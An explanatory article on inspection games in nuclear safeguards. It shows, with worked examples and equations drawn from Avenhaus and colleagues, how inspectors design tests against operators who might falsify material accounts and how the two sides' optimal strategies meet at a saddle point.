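# Inspection games for verifying records that an operator may have falsified

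## Why does checking an operator's records call for a game as well as a statistical test?

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a contest between a party that may gain by breaking a set of rules and an inspector who checks whether that party follows them. The inspector lacks the time or instruments to check everything, and the other party knows this. Researchers have built inspection games for tax audits, ticket checks on trains, pollution limits and arms control treaties.

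Nuclear safeguards inspectors spend much of their effort on records. The operator of a plant that handles uranium or plutonium measures the material and records the results. An inspector, usually from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies the peaceful use of nuclear material, has to decide whether to believe those records. Removing material from its declared use is called diversion, and deliberately misstating a record is called falsification. The operator decides whether to falsify, by how much and in which records. The inspector decides which records to check and how large a discrepancy should raise an alarm. The inspector could make this decision using statistics alone if they already knew what the operator had done, but the operator chooses in secret and takes the inspector's methods into account.

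### The operator keeps the books

The IAEA set out the arrangement in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), its template for agreements under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Safeguards under these agreements aim to detect a diversion of significant size in good time and to deter one "by the risk of early detection". The state and its operators keep the records. They divide the plants into material balance areas, each with its own account. For every area, the operator logs what comes in and goes out, and periodically measures what is on hand. The state then has 30 days to send the IAEA a balance.

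IAEA inspectors may examine the records and take their own measurements, and the template encourages random sampling to limit costs. It also requires the agency to make full use of the state's accounting system and avoid duplicating it unnecessarily.

What comes out at the end, for each area, is one number: the material unaccounted for (MUF), the amount that the books show minus the amount that the operator found at the stocktaking. The IAEA, in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), writes it as

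MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the sum of increases, Y the sum of decreases and PE the physical inventory at the end. In a plant that processes powders or liquids a MUF somewhat off zero is normal, because no one can measure such material exactly.

All four terms on the right come from the operator. The inspector re-measures a random sample of the items they cover and, if the two sets of measurements agree well enough, calculates the balance from the operator's figures. *Accountancy Verification* (1996), a chapter of Avenhaus and Canty's *Compliance Quantified*, opens by asking why inspectors should use the operator's data in their decision when the possibility of falsification is the reason for having inspectors. The IAEA also estimates MUF from its own inspectors' measurements, but that estimate is only partly independent of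 the operator's data. The inspectors scale up their sample using the operator's declared total for each group of similar items (a stratum), and where they have measured nothing in a stratum, they use the operator's figure unchanged.

### How a false record hides missing material

Suppose a store starts with ten drums of uranium oxide, each holding 10 kg. Five more drums arrive and four leave, so the books show eleven drums and 110 kg. Before the stocktaking, the operator takes 2 kg out of one drum. At the stocktaking, the operator can either record the 8 kg that remain in the drum or leave it listed at 10 kg.

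| | Drum listed at 8 kg | Drum listed at 10 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning inventory | 100 | 100 |
| Receipts | 50 | 50 |
| Shipments | 40 | 40 |
| Book inventory | 110 | 110 |
| Ending inventory, as reported | 108 | 110 |
| MUF | 2 | 0 |

In the right-hand column the account closes perfectly and 2 kg of uranium oxide are gone. The operator did not even have to invent a figure. Leaving the old one in place was enough, and the IAEA counts that as falsification, because the record no longer matches the drum. (The left-hand column shows the other way to divert: report the loss honestly and hope that it passes for measurement error.)

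The inspector cannot detect the overstated drum from the reported figures alone and has to measure it. The inspector can then calculate the paired difference, which is the operator's reported value minus the inspector's measurement of the same item. This difference is 10 − 8 = 2 kg for the falsified drum and zero for the other ten, apart from measurement error.

### Two ways to be wrong

Those errors make a statistical test necessary. The operator's scale is slightly off and so is the inspector's, so paired differences scatter around zero even when the operator is honest. The standard deviation of that scatter, σ, is 1 kg in the example. Only the ratio of the missing amount to σ matters, so the same results hold for 20 grams missing and a σ of 10 grams. With a σ of 1 kg, a difference of 1.5 kg might mean theft or measurement error.

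A hypothesis test is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding between two hypotheses. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) takes as the null hypothesis that the operator has behaved legally and as the alternative that the operator has not. The inspector raises an alarm when the data fall in a specified region, here when the paired difference exceeds a threshold. The false-alarm probability, α, is the probability of an alarm when the operator reported honestly. The non-detection probability, β, is the probability of no alarm when the operator falsified the records. The detection probability is 1 − β.

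If the errors follow the normal distribution and the inspector measures the drum from which 2 kg are missing, three possible thresholds give these figures:

| Alarm if the difference exceeds | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 kg | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1.64 kg | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 2.33 kg | 0.01 | 0.63 |

An inspector who allows almost no false alarms will miss most removals of this size. Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires better instruments or more measurements. False alarms also do harm, because an honest operator has to answer an accusation and the inspector has to spend effort clearing it up.

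### The best test against a known falsification

Once the inspector has settled on a tolerable α, the sensible aim is the smallest possible β. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved this problem in 1933. Let x stand for everything the inspector has measured, f₀(x) for the probability density of those data if the operator was honest, and f₁(x) for their density under one particular falsification. The likelihood ratio is

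L(x) = f₁(x) / f₀(x)

and it tells the inspector how many times more probable the data are under the falsification than under honesty. The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that the inspector should raise an alarm when L(x) exceeds a constant λ, with λ set so that the false-alarm probability comes out at exactly α. No other test with the same α, or a smaller one, has a lower β against that falsification. Statisticians call it the most powerful test. (If the data can take only certain values, the inspector may also need a coin toss for the case L(x) = λ. With continuous measurement errors this makes no difference.)

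For a single drum the lemma gives a comfortable answer. If μ is the amount missing and d the paired difference, then

L(d) = exp[(μd − μ²/2) / σ²]

which rises with d for every positive μ. So "alarm if d is large" is the best test against a removal of 2 kg, and also against 1 kg or 5 kg. The inspector does not need to know how much the operator took, and has no use yet for game theory.

With two drums the comfort is gone. Call them A and B, with paired differences d_A and d_B, independent errors, and missing amounts μ_A and μ_B. The likelihood ratio is now large exactly when

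μ_A d_A + μ_B d_B

is large. The best test weights each difference by the amount that the operator took from that drum. In other words, the inspector would need the operator's plan in order to write down the test against it.

A test that is the best possible against one falsification can be useless against another of the same size, so guessing the operator's plan is risky. Suppose the inspector guesses that all 2 kg came from drum A. The best test under the lemma then uses d_A alone, and at α = 0.05 it misses the removal with probability 0.36 if the guess is right. An operator who knows or suspects this will take the 2 kg from drum B. The difference for drum A is then pure measurement error, so the probability of an alarm drops to 0.05 and β is 0.95.

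Statisticians also face uncertain alternative hypotheses in other settings, such as quality control, but Avenhaus and Krieger point out that quality control has no adversary who acts strategically. A faulty filling machine does not start to underfill different drums because someone has changed the test. An engineer can therefore estimate from a factory's past output where faults tend to occur and design the test around that estimate. An operator with something to hide, however, can read the same estimate and falsify records elsewhere. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) accordingly treats inspection as a hypothesis test extended into a game, because the inspected party can manipulate the data.

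The inspector's problem therefore changes. Suppose the operator needs to remove a total amount M and may spread it over the records in any way that adds up to M. Among all tests with the tolerable α, the inspector now looks for the one whose β is smallest when the operator has replied to it as well as possible:

minimise over tests the maximum over falsification plans of β(test, plan)

### Equilibrium and saddle point

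John Nash's notion of equilibrium describes where such reasoning can come to rest. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each side, from which neither side gains by departing alone. In the contest over β whatever the operator gains the inspector loses, and an equilibrium of a game like that has a name of its own, a saddle point. If δ* is the inspector's test and μ* the operator's falsification plan, they form a saddle point when

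β(δ*, μ) ≤ β(δ*, μ*) ≤ β(δ, μ*)

for every other plan μ and every other test δ with the same α. The left-hand inequality means that the operator cannot find a plan that hides better from δ*. The right-hand one means that the inspector cannot find a better test against μ*, which is to say that δ* is the Neyman–Pearson test against μ*. So the lemma keeps its use. The inspector can work out the best test against a suspected worst plan, and then check whether that plan really is the operator's best reply to the test.

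In a simple version of the two-drum example, each side has two options. The operator takes either 2 kg from drum A or 1 kg from each drum. The inspector measures both drums and tests either the difference for A alone or the sum of the two differences, with α = 0.05 in both cases. The entries are values of β, which the inspector wants low and the operator wants high.

| | 2 kg from A | 1 kg from each |
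|---|---|---|
| Test A alone | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Test the sum | 0.59 | 0.59 |

From the top left, the operator can raise β from 0.36 to 0.74 by splitting the removal. The inspector can then lower it to 0.59 by testing the sum. The bottom right is the saddle point because the operator gains nothing by going back to drum A, and the inspector would raise β by 0.15 by going back to the narrower test.

The bottom-left cell has the same β but is not an equilibrium, because against an operator who takes everything from A, the inspector would switch to testing A alone and get a β of 0.36. The operator splits the removal to take away the inspector's reason to narrow the test. A real operator has many more than two plans, and a real inspector has unlimited tests to choose from, so it takes a general proof to show that adding up the differences is still best.

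Some games have no pair of fixed choices that both sides would keep. Suppose an inspector has time to measure only one of two drums, A and B, the operator takes everything from one of them, and there is no measurement error. If the inspector is sure to measure A, the operator takes from B. But if the operator is sure to take from B, the inspector measures B, and the operator then does better by taking from A. The game settles only if both sides choose a drum by coin toss. The operator then escapes detection with probability one half, and neither side can improve its chances by changing only its own behaviour. Such random choices are called mixed strategies. They give inspectors a reason for random sampling that has little to do with representative samples, which is that a sample the operator can predict protects only the drums in it.

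The two sides' interests need not be exactly opposed, and when they are not, an equilibrium is not a saddle point. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) analyses ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where each check costs the transport company money that the passenger does not gain. In equilibrium, the company checks a passenger with probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, and the passenger travels without a ticket with probability equal to the cost of a check divided by the fine. With invented figures of 3 euros for the fare, 60 for the fine and 6 for each check, the company would check one passenger in twenty, and one in ten would travel without a ticket.

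Munich's figures fitted this only in part. Checks were roughly as frequent as the formula requires, but fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors, whereas in equilibrium they should cover all of it. Avenhaus suspects that differences in how often and when passengers travel played a part, and that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors in time, which would mean the checks were not random enough.

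The choice between the two kinds of game depends on what the inspector wants to know. If the inspector assumes the operator will falsify and asks only how to detect it, the two sides compete over β, and the answer depends on technical quantities such as σ and the number of measurements. If the inspector asks whether the operator will falsify, the answer also depends on how much each side values the outcomes, including a false alarm, which hurts both. Officials and political scientists have objected that the whole approach presumes bad faith in states that have signed a treaty. The reply in Avenhaus is that no one can show honest reporting to be an equilibrium without working out what a state would gain by departing from it. That seems logically right to me, but the payoffs remain hard to measure.

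### From test bans to nuclear accounts

The idea that someone may have rigged the population an inspector samples is older than the NPT. Dresher (1962) based a game on this idea in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum. The inspector in the game may examine a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons coming off an assembly line under a production limit, or seismic events under a ban on nuclear tests. Dresher derived the best sampling procedure for a given number of inspections and population size. In the same years, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of inspection.

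*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides the work that followed into three phases. From about 1961 to 1968, researchers concentrated on a test ban treaty, using game models but paying less attention to measurement error. After 1968, inspectors under the NPT had to verify material accounts, and accounts of powders and solutions never balance exactly, so researchers had to build statistical decision theory into the games. Most of the theory of falsified records grew out of this second phase, which lasted until about 1985.

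The third phase came with more intrusive treaties, namely the agreement on intermediate-range nuclear forces, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and with perceived failures of NPT safeguards in Iraq and North Korea. In response, researchers turned to how the technical and political sides of verification interact. Later authors also produced so many games about the timing of inspections that Avenhaus and Krieger wrote their book partly to sort out which assumptions belong to which model.

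## If every record is re-measured, which test is best and how should the operator falsify?

If the inspector re-measures every item in a store, no falsified record can escape by being left out of a sample, so only measurement error can hide the falsification. For each record, the inspector has the difference between the recorded and re-measured values, and must decide from all these differences together whether to raise an alarm.

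An item-by-item test raises an alarm if any single difference exceeds a threshold. The D-test (D for "difference") adds up all the differences and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. An inspector could also weight the differences, square them, or count how many are positive. Under fairly mild conditions, none of these rules beats the D-test against an operator who falsifies as well as possible. The proof uses only the Neyman–Pearson lemma and a little algebra.

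### The operator spreads M and the inspector picks a test

The operator overstates record i by μ_i ≥ 0, and the N overstatements add up to a fixed total M. The paired difference d_i is then normally distributed with mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i. Both sides know the σ_i, and for now the errors in different records are independent. The inspector may use any test whose false-alarm probability is at most α, and the payoff is the detection probability.

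The game fixes the total at M, although a real operator could take a little more or less. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, justify this with the idea of a critical mass. Any smaller amount is worthless to the operator and harmless to the inspector, and any larger amount has the same effect as the critical mass. The answer would not change if the operator could exceed M, because every extra kilogram makes the D-test more likely to raise an alarm.

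The inspector also takes α as given here. Avenhaus and Zamir justify this by starting from a larger game in which both sides have payoffs for false alarms, detected falsification and undetected falsification. In equilibrium, these payoffs determine α, and the test and the falsification plan are the ones that solve the zero-sum game at that α. The inspector can therefore solve the zero-sum game for any given α before choosing α.

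### Two steps to the saddle point

Begin with an inspector who has somehow learned the operator's plan. With normal, independent errors, the Neyman–Pearson test against that plan raises an alarm when the weighted sum

W = μ₁d₁/σ₁² + … + μ_N d_N/σ_N²

is large. The weights now depend on the errors as well as on the overstatements, so a more precisely measured record counts for more. Now define G by

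G² = μ₁²/σ₁² + … + μ_N²/σ_N²

If the operator is honest, W has mean 0 and standard deviation G. If the operator follows the plan, W has mean G² and the same standard deviation. Let Φ be the standard normal distribution function and U its inverse, so that U(0.95) = 1.645. To keep the false-alarm probability at α, the inspector sets the threshold for W at G × U(1 − α), and the detection probability comes out as

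1 − β = Φ(G − U(1 − α))

G therefore measures how easily an inspector who knows the plan can detect it. A cautious operator, who assumes the worst about what the inspector knows, looks for the plan with the smallest G. Beedgen takes the same approach in a doctoral thesis on nuclear safeguards, *Statistische Untersuchungen zur optimalen Datenauswertungsprozedur in der internationalen Spaltstoffflußkontrolle*. Beedgen constructs the Neyman–Pearson test for each admissible falsification, finds the falsification for which that test has the least power, and then checks whether that falsification and its test form a saddle point.

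To find the smallest G, imagine the operator moving a few grams of overstatement from record i to record j. The shift changes G² in proportion to μ_j/σ_j² − μ_i/σ_i². As long as these ratios differ between records, some shift will lower G, so at the minimum they must all be equal. Each overstatement is then proportional to the error variance of its record:

μ_i = M σ_i² / S², where S² = σ₁² + … + σ_N²

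Under the variance-proportional plan, G equals M/S and the weights μ_i/σ_i² in W are all equal, so W is a multiple of the sum D = d₁ + … + d_N. The best test against this plan is therefore the D-test, which raises an alarm when D exceeds S × U(1 − α). This proves half of the saddle-point condition, namely that the inspector cannot improve on the D-test against this plan.

The other half is easier. Suppose the inspector uses the D-test and the operator tries some other split of M. The sum D has mean M however the operator divides the overstatement, and its standard deviation is S in every case. The detection probability is therefore

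1 − β = Φ(M/S − U(1 − α))

for all splits alike, and the operator cannot gain by changing the plan. Neither side can do better alone, which makes the pair a saddle point.

Two drums with unequal measurement errors show why the operator divides the falsification according to the error variances. Let σ be 1 kg for drum A and 2 kg for drum B, with M = 5 kg and α = 0.05. The middle column gives the detection probability if the inspector knows the operator's plan and uses the best test against it.

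| Overstatement of A and B | Best test against this plan | D-test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kg and 0 kg | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 2.5 kg and 2.5 kg | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 0 kg and 5 kg | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 1 kg and 4 kg | 0.72 | 0.72 |

An operator who wants to hide 5 kg should overstate drum B by 4 kg and drum A by 1 kg. This is harder to detect than putting all 5 kg in drum B, even though B's measurement is the less accurate one. The overstatement is split in proportion to the variance of each drum's measurement error. B's error is twice as large as A's, so its variance is four times as large.

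The D-test gives 0.72 against every split. As in the simpler two-drum game, however, the operator must also leave the inspector no reason to change the test, and only the variance-proportional plan does that.

Tanaka, Sawada and colleagues (2024), in *Covert Vehicle Misguidance and Its Detection*, prove this uniqueness for a game with the same structure. They start from an earlier field experiment in which researchers used false GPS signals to lead a 65-metre yacht off course. A careful attacker could make the deviation look like the effect of currents and wind. In the game, the attacker adds drift to the path of a vehicle that also wanders at random, and must bring the vehicle into an unsafe region with at least a given probability. This requirement sets a minimum for the total drift, just as M does for the total overstatement. Tanaka and colleagues find that the attacker should apply a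 constant drift throughout, and that the detector should use only the vehicle's final position, even though it sees the entire path. The final position is the sum of all the small movements, so this is the D-test in continuous time.

The main theorem there assumes that the attacker fixes the drift in advance and cannot react to what the vehicle does. This assumption is restrictive for a ship under way, but it matters little at a single stocktaking if the operator has to submit the records before the inspector measures anything.

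Avenhaus and Zamir point out that the operator does not need to randomize when the inspector measures every drum. The operator can use a single falsification plan, and the detection probability does not rise even if the inspector guesses it. The inspector can likewise disclose the D-test and its threshold without lowering the detection probability.

### A store with 25 drums

As an example, suppose a store holds 25 drums of about 50 kg each, and σ is 1 kg for every paired difference. This σ is 2 per cent of a drum's content, and Beedgen writes that measurement errors in nuclear material can be 2 per cent or more. The operator wants to hide the loss of 10 kg, and the inspector accepts a false-alarm probability of 0.05 for the whole store.

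All the variances are equal, so the saddle-point plan is an even spread, with each drum overstated by 0.4 kg. The sum of the 25 differences has a standard deviation of √25 × 1 = 5 kg, and the D-test raises an alarm above 1.645 × 5 = 8.2 kg. Its detection probability is

Φ(10/5 − 1.645) = Φ(0.355) = 0.64

An inspector who tests item by item faces a different problem. Each of the 25 comparisons is a chance to accuse an honest operator, and to keep the overall false-alarm probability at 0.05 the inspector can allow only about 0.002 for each drum. That puts the threshold at 2.87 kg. A drum overstated by 0.4 kg exceeds it with probability 0.0067, and the probability that at least one of the 25 does so is

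1 − (1 − 0.0067)²⁵ ≈ 0.16

The D-test has a fourfold advantage because overstatements and random errors add up differently. Over 25 drums, the overstatement grows 25-fold, from 0.4 kg to 10 kg, but the standard deviation of the random errors grows only fivefold because the errors partly cancel. The inspector gets this benefit only by adding up the differences.

The results change if the operator concentrates the falsification in fewer drums. The last column is for an inspector who knows which drums the operator overstated.

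| Drums overstated | Overstatement of each | D-test | Item-by-item test | Best test with the plan known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 kg | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2 kg | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1 kg | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| 25 | 0.4 kg | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

In the top row, one drum is 10 kg short, which is ten times the standard deviation and obvious to anyone reading down the list. The D-test still misses the shortfall more than a third of the time, because it adds up all the differences and the errors of the other 24 drums can hide it. The D-test is the best test in the sense that it has the highest guaranteed detection probability, but other tests can do far better against a clumsy operator.

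An inspector who worries about both kinds of operator can run both tests and split the permitted false-alarm probability between them. With 0.025 for each, the combination is almost certain to catch 10 kg missing from one drum. Against the even spread, its detection probability is between 0.52 and 0.56, down from 0.64. A well-informed operator would benefit from that reduction, but it seems reasonable to me because it is hard to be sure that a real operator has worked out the best plan.

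The model counts only detection through the inspector's measurements, but spreading the falsification evenly also gives other people more chances to notice it. Someone has to remove 0.4 kg from each of 25 drums, or alter 25 records, and a colleague or a camera could catch any of these acts. An operator who also fears witnesses might prefer fewer, larger falsifications, which is another reason to keep an item-by-item test alongside the sum.

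In *Verification of Nuclear Material Balances*, Avenhaus, Beedgen and Neu (1980) studied a plant near Hanau in Germany that made fuel elements from highly enriched uranium. Their main model assumes that the operator falsifies every record in a class of similar items by the same amount, which makes the D-test the Neyman–Pearson test for a given total falsification. In a second version, the operator falsifies only some of the records. They could not determine the optimal test for that version, so they used the D-test as a reasonable choice. When the inspector checks every record, the saddle-point argument removes some of the arbitrariness, because the operator would choose equal amounts within a class of equally well-measured items anyway and could not lower the D-test's detection probability by choosing different ones.

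Avenhaus, Battenberg and Falkowski (1991), in *Optimal Data Verification Tests*, later proved that the D-test is optimal when the inspector checks all the records, and derived the operator's matching falsification strategies. The answer can differ when the inspector checks only some of the records, because the operator may then gain from leaving some unfalsified.

### When the errors move together

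Of the assumptions so far, independence is the most likely to fail. A scale that reads a little high does so for every drum it weighs, so the errors are correlated. The saddle point still exists in that case, but the formula for the plan is more general.

Collect the paired differences in a column d and the overstatements in a column μ. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the errors. Its diagonal holds the variances σ_i², and its other entries describe how far the errors of two records move together. Let **1** be a column of N ones, and let a prime turn a column into a row, so that **1**'μ is the sum of the overstatements, M. The best test against a known plan now raises an alarm when μ'Σ⁻¹d is large, and its detection probability is

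1 − β = Φ(√(μ'Σ⁻¹μ) − U(1 − α))

The operator again wants the expression under the root to be small. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about products of sums, sets the limit:

M² = (**1**'μ)² ≤ (**1**'Σ**1**) × (μ'Σ⁻¹μ)

The two sides are equal only when μ is proportional to Σ**1**. Scaling the amounts so that they add up to M gives the operator's plan and the value of the game:

μ* = M Σ**1** / (**1**'Σ**1**)

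1 − β = Φ(M/√(**1**'Σ**1**) − U(1 − α))

For this plan Σ⁻¹μ* has the same entry for every record, so the best test is again the D-test. The variance of the sum D is **1**'Σ**1**, so the D-test still has the same power against every split of M. Avenhaus and Zamir state this general result and credit it to earlier work by Avenhaus. They use it mainly for successive material balances, where it leads to a test of the total MUF over the whole period.

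Entry i of Σ**1** is the covariance between the error of record i and the total error. The operator therefore makes the largest overstatements in the records whose errors have the largest covariance with the total error. If the errors are independent, that covariance is σ_i², and the formula reduces to the earlier plan.

The plan works only if none of its entries is negative, because the operator in this game can overstate a record but not understate it. Each record's error must therefore have a nonnegative covariance with the total error. Errors from a shared scale meet this condition because they push all the differences the same way. The condition can fail when errors strongly offset each other, as they may in successive material balances, where the stocktaking that closes one account opens the next.

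For two records, the condition fails if the correlation ρ between the errors is below −σ₁/σ₂ or below −σ₂/σ₁. Suppose σ₁ = 1 kg, σ₂ = 3 kg, ρ = −0.8 and M = 4 kg. Under the formula, the operator overstates record 2 by 5.1 kg and understates record 1 by 1.1 kg. If the operator may not understate a record, its best plan is to overstate record 2 by the full 4 kg.

The inspector can then improve on the D-test. The best test uses d₂ + 2.4 d₁, which gives more weight to the record the operator left alone. Because the errors tend to have opposite signs, an unusually low d₁ suggests that measurement error has pushed d₂ up, while an unusually high d₁ suggests that error has pushed d₂ down and may be hiding an overstatement. With α = 0.05, this test detects the falsification with probability 0.72, compared with 0.54 for the D-test. Avenhaus and Zamir state their general theorem without a condition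 on Σ, although they require the diverted amounts to be non-negative. They deal with the exception later, for two periods, and find that in that case the operator diverts everything in the period with the less precise measurement.

### Why more records do not remove a shared error

In the formula, a shared error only increases **1**'Σ**1**, but this can severely reduce the probability of detection even when the correlation looks negligible.

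Avenhaus, Beedgen and Neu describe each measurement as the true value plus two errors. The random error is new for each item. The calibration error is common to all the items in a class, because they depend on the same calibration. If σ_r and σ_s are the standard deviations of the random and the shared part of a paired difference, the sum over N items has variance

N σ_r² + N² σ_s²

The random parts partly cancel, so the variance of their sum grows in proportion to N. The shared part is the same error added N times, so its variance grows in proportion to N².

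Return to the 25 drums and keep the total variance of each difference at 1 kg². Let 0.9 of it be random and 0.1 shared, which gives a correlation of 0.1 between any two differences. The variance of the sum is now

25 × 0.9 + 625 × 0.1 = 22.5 + 62.5 = 85

and its standard deviation is 9.2 kg where it used to be 5 kg. The shared part accounts for a tenth of the variance in each record and almost three quarters of the variance in the sum. To keep α at 0.05, the inspector has to raise the threshold to 15.2 kg, well above the 10 kg that are missing. The detection probability becomes

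Φ(10/9.22 − 1.645) = Φ(−0.56) = 0.29

down from 0.64. If the inspector overlooks the correlation and keeps the old threshold of 8.2 kg, the false-alarm probability rises to 0.19, almost four times the intended level.

No other test will recover the loss. Every drum has the same relation to the total, so the even spread and the D-test remain the saddle point, and 0.29 is the most that any test with this α can guarantee. The physical reason is that an overstatement of 0.4 kg in every drum produces the same pattern in the data as a scale error of 0.4 kg. Comparing the drums with one another doesn't help, because both the overstatement and the shared error cancel out of every comparison. The inspector can use only the size of the common shift, and a shift of 0.4 kg is not unusual when the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.32 kg.

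Nor does it help to collect more records of the same kind. Suppose the store grows and the operator goes on overstating every drum by 0.4 kg, so that the total missing amount grows with it. The D-test then has these detection probabilities:

| Number of drums | Total missing | Independent errors | Correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 kg | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 40 kg | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 160 kg | 1.00 | 0.35 |

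With independent errors, a larger store gives the operator away. Tanaka and colleagues find a similar effect in their vehicle game, where the probability of missing the attack falls exponentially as the detector observes for longer. With a shared error, the detection probability approaches a ceiling of

Φ(0.4/0.316 − 1.645) = 0.35

and stays there however many drums the store holds. The missing amount and the shared error both grow in proportion to N, so their ratio never improves. For the same reason, weighing the original 25 drums again and again on one scale cannot lift the detection probability above 0.35, even if it removed the random error completely.

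The inspector has to attack the shared error itself, by calibrating the instrument better or by breaking up the group that depends on it. Suppose the whole shared error comes from the inspector's scale. If the inspector uses five separately calibrated scales for five drums each, the five calibration errors are independent and partly cancel. The variance of the sum drops from 85 to 35, and the detection probability rises from 0.29 to 0.52, without a single extra measurement. (If part of the shared error comes from the operator's instrument, the gain is smaller, because that part remains in the records.)

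When groups of items are calibrated separately, the operator prefers to overstate items in larger groups by more. Each item in a group of size N is overstated in proportion to σ_r² + N σ_s². For example, if one scale serves 20 of the drums and another serves the remaining 5, with the same error variances as before, each drum in the larger group is overstated by about twice as much as each drum in the smaller one.

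All of this requires the inspector to know σ_r and σ_s separately, and an error in σ_s matters most in a large store. The usual practice in safeguards is to estimate the relative standard deviations of the random and systematic errors for each measurement method (Bonner and colleagues, 2017). According to the European Safeguards Research and Development Association (ESARDA) page *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials*, the IAEA has more than 30 years of its own verification measurements, paired with the values that states declared. IAEA evaluators calculate initial estimates from these pairs, and a network of experts from safeguards authorities, laboratories and plants then agrees on revised values.

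For the German fuel plant, Avenhaus, Beedgen and Neu relied on accuracies that the plant's own staff supplied, and they warned that experiments had not yet confirmed some of them. The inspected party therefore influenced the standard used to judge its own records. An operator can also influence estimates based on historical differences. If it has overstated every item by a steady amount for years, the past data contain that overstatement, and an analyst may mistake it for a calibration error. The estimate of σ_s is then too high, and so is the threshold for the next inspection. Pooling data from many plants reduces the effect of any one operator, but this doesn't help an inspector who estimates σ_s mainly from a single plant's history.

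## If only some records can be checked, how many should be checked and in which groups?

In a technical manual from the early 1980s, the IAEA works through the accounts of a plant that makes fuel from low-enriched uranium. The plant has 67,730 items in seven strata. Inspectors can catch a large diversion with probability 0.95 by checking fewer than 1,000 items, as long as the operator hides the diversion by gross falsification.

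When the inspector checks only a sample, the operator can escape detection because the sample contains none of the false records. Attributes sampling isolates this possibility by assuming that the inspector recognises every falsified record in the sample and never mistakes an honest record for a false one. Avenhaus and Canty (1996), in *Attributes Sampling*, contrast it with variables sampling, in which measurement errors make the comparison uncertain and false alarms are possible. With attributes sampling, α is zero and there is no threshold to set, so the inspector only has to decide how many records to check and which ones.

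### The chance of drawing a false record

Suppose the operator has falsified r of N records and the inspector checks k of them, chosen at random. The first false record escapes with probability 1 − k/N. If it does, all k checks fall among the other N − 1 records, so the second false record escapes with probability 1 − k/(N − 1), and so on. The non-detection probability is the product of r such factors:

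β = (1 − k/N) × (1 − k/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − k/(N − r + 1))

This is the hypergeometric probability of finding no false record. It also equals the number of possible samples that avoid all r false records, divided by the number of all possible samples. If r is small compared with N, the factors are almost equal, and the detection probability is approximately

1 − β ≈ 1 − (1 − k/N)^r

The approximation replaces every factor after the first with a larger one, so it understates the detection probability. The error is usually small, but the IAEA manual warns that it can be serious when a large share of the records is false. With ten records, five of them false, and five checks, the approximation gives a β of 0.031, but the true value is 0.004. A sixth check would make detection certain, because there are only five genuine records.

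If the records are all alike, both sides do best to choose at random, as they did when the inspector could measure only one of two drums. This holds only if the operator must commit to the records before learning which ones the inspector will check. *Optimization of Safeguards Effort* (Avenhaus, Frick and colleagues, 1974) describes a case where that condition fails. In a reprocessing plant, where workers separate plutonium and uranium from used fuel, the inspector can verify the volume of a batch only right after the operator has measured it, because the batch then enters the process and loses its identity. The operator can watch which batches the inspector measures and falsify only the others, so checking only some of the batches will never catch a false volume. Concentration records are safer, because the plant can store samples of the liquid until the end of the campaign, when the inspector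 can choose which ones to check.

### Why the operator prefers a few large falsifications

A store holds 200 cans, each containing 2 kg of plutonium. The operator wants to remove 8 kg, and the inspector checks 20 cans. The operator can empty four cans or take less from each of a larger number.

| Cans falsified | Missing from each | Detection probability (exact) | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
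| 4 | 2 kg | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 1 kg | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 0.5 kg | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 40 | 0.2 kg | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Every additional false record gives the inspector another chance to find one, and finding one is enough to detect the falsification. The operator should therefore falsify as few records as possible, each by as much as possible. When the inspector re-measured all the drums, the operator did best to spread the falsification across them, because only measurement error could hide it. With attributes sampling, measurement error hides nothing, so the operator has to rely on the false records being left out of the sample.

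The first limit on this strategy is how much each item contains. The operator can take at most 2 kg from a 2 kg can, and so needs at least four cans. The limit may be tighter for an operator who inflates a recorded figure than for one who removes material and leaves the record unchanged. Avenhaus and colleagues note that the inspector knows how much batches normally vary, and that an overstatement has to stay within that variation.

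### How many records to check

If each item holds an amount x, an operator who needs M has to falsify at least M/x items. Putting r = M/x into the approximation and solving for k gives the sample size that holds the non-detection probability to β:

k = N(1 − β^(x/M))

The inspector rounds the result up. For the plutonium store, with N = 200, x = 2 kg, M = 8 kg and β = 0.1, the exponent is one quarter and

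k = 200 × (1 − 0.1^0.25) = 200 × 0.438 = 87.5

so the inspector checks 88 cans. That is a large share of the store, because the operator needs to falsify only four.

The exact formula shows that 87 would have done, with a β of 0.0995. The difference is typical. Two IAEA statisticians, Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, found that the exact calculation gives either the same sample size or up to three items fewer in every case relevant to safeguards. They recommend it where samples are expensive. The IAEA manual also offers a closer approximation,

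k ≈ ½(1 − β^(x/M)) × (2N − M/x + 1)

which gives 87 for the plutonium store.

All of this assumes that a check finds whatever is missing, but a quick check may find only large shortfalls. In the manual's example, an inspector tips a container to feel whether it holds about the recorded weight. That would reveal a container less than half full, but probably not one with a tenth missing. An operator who knows this will take slightly less from each item than the quick check can detect.

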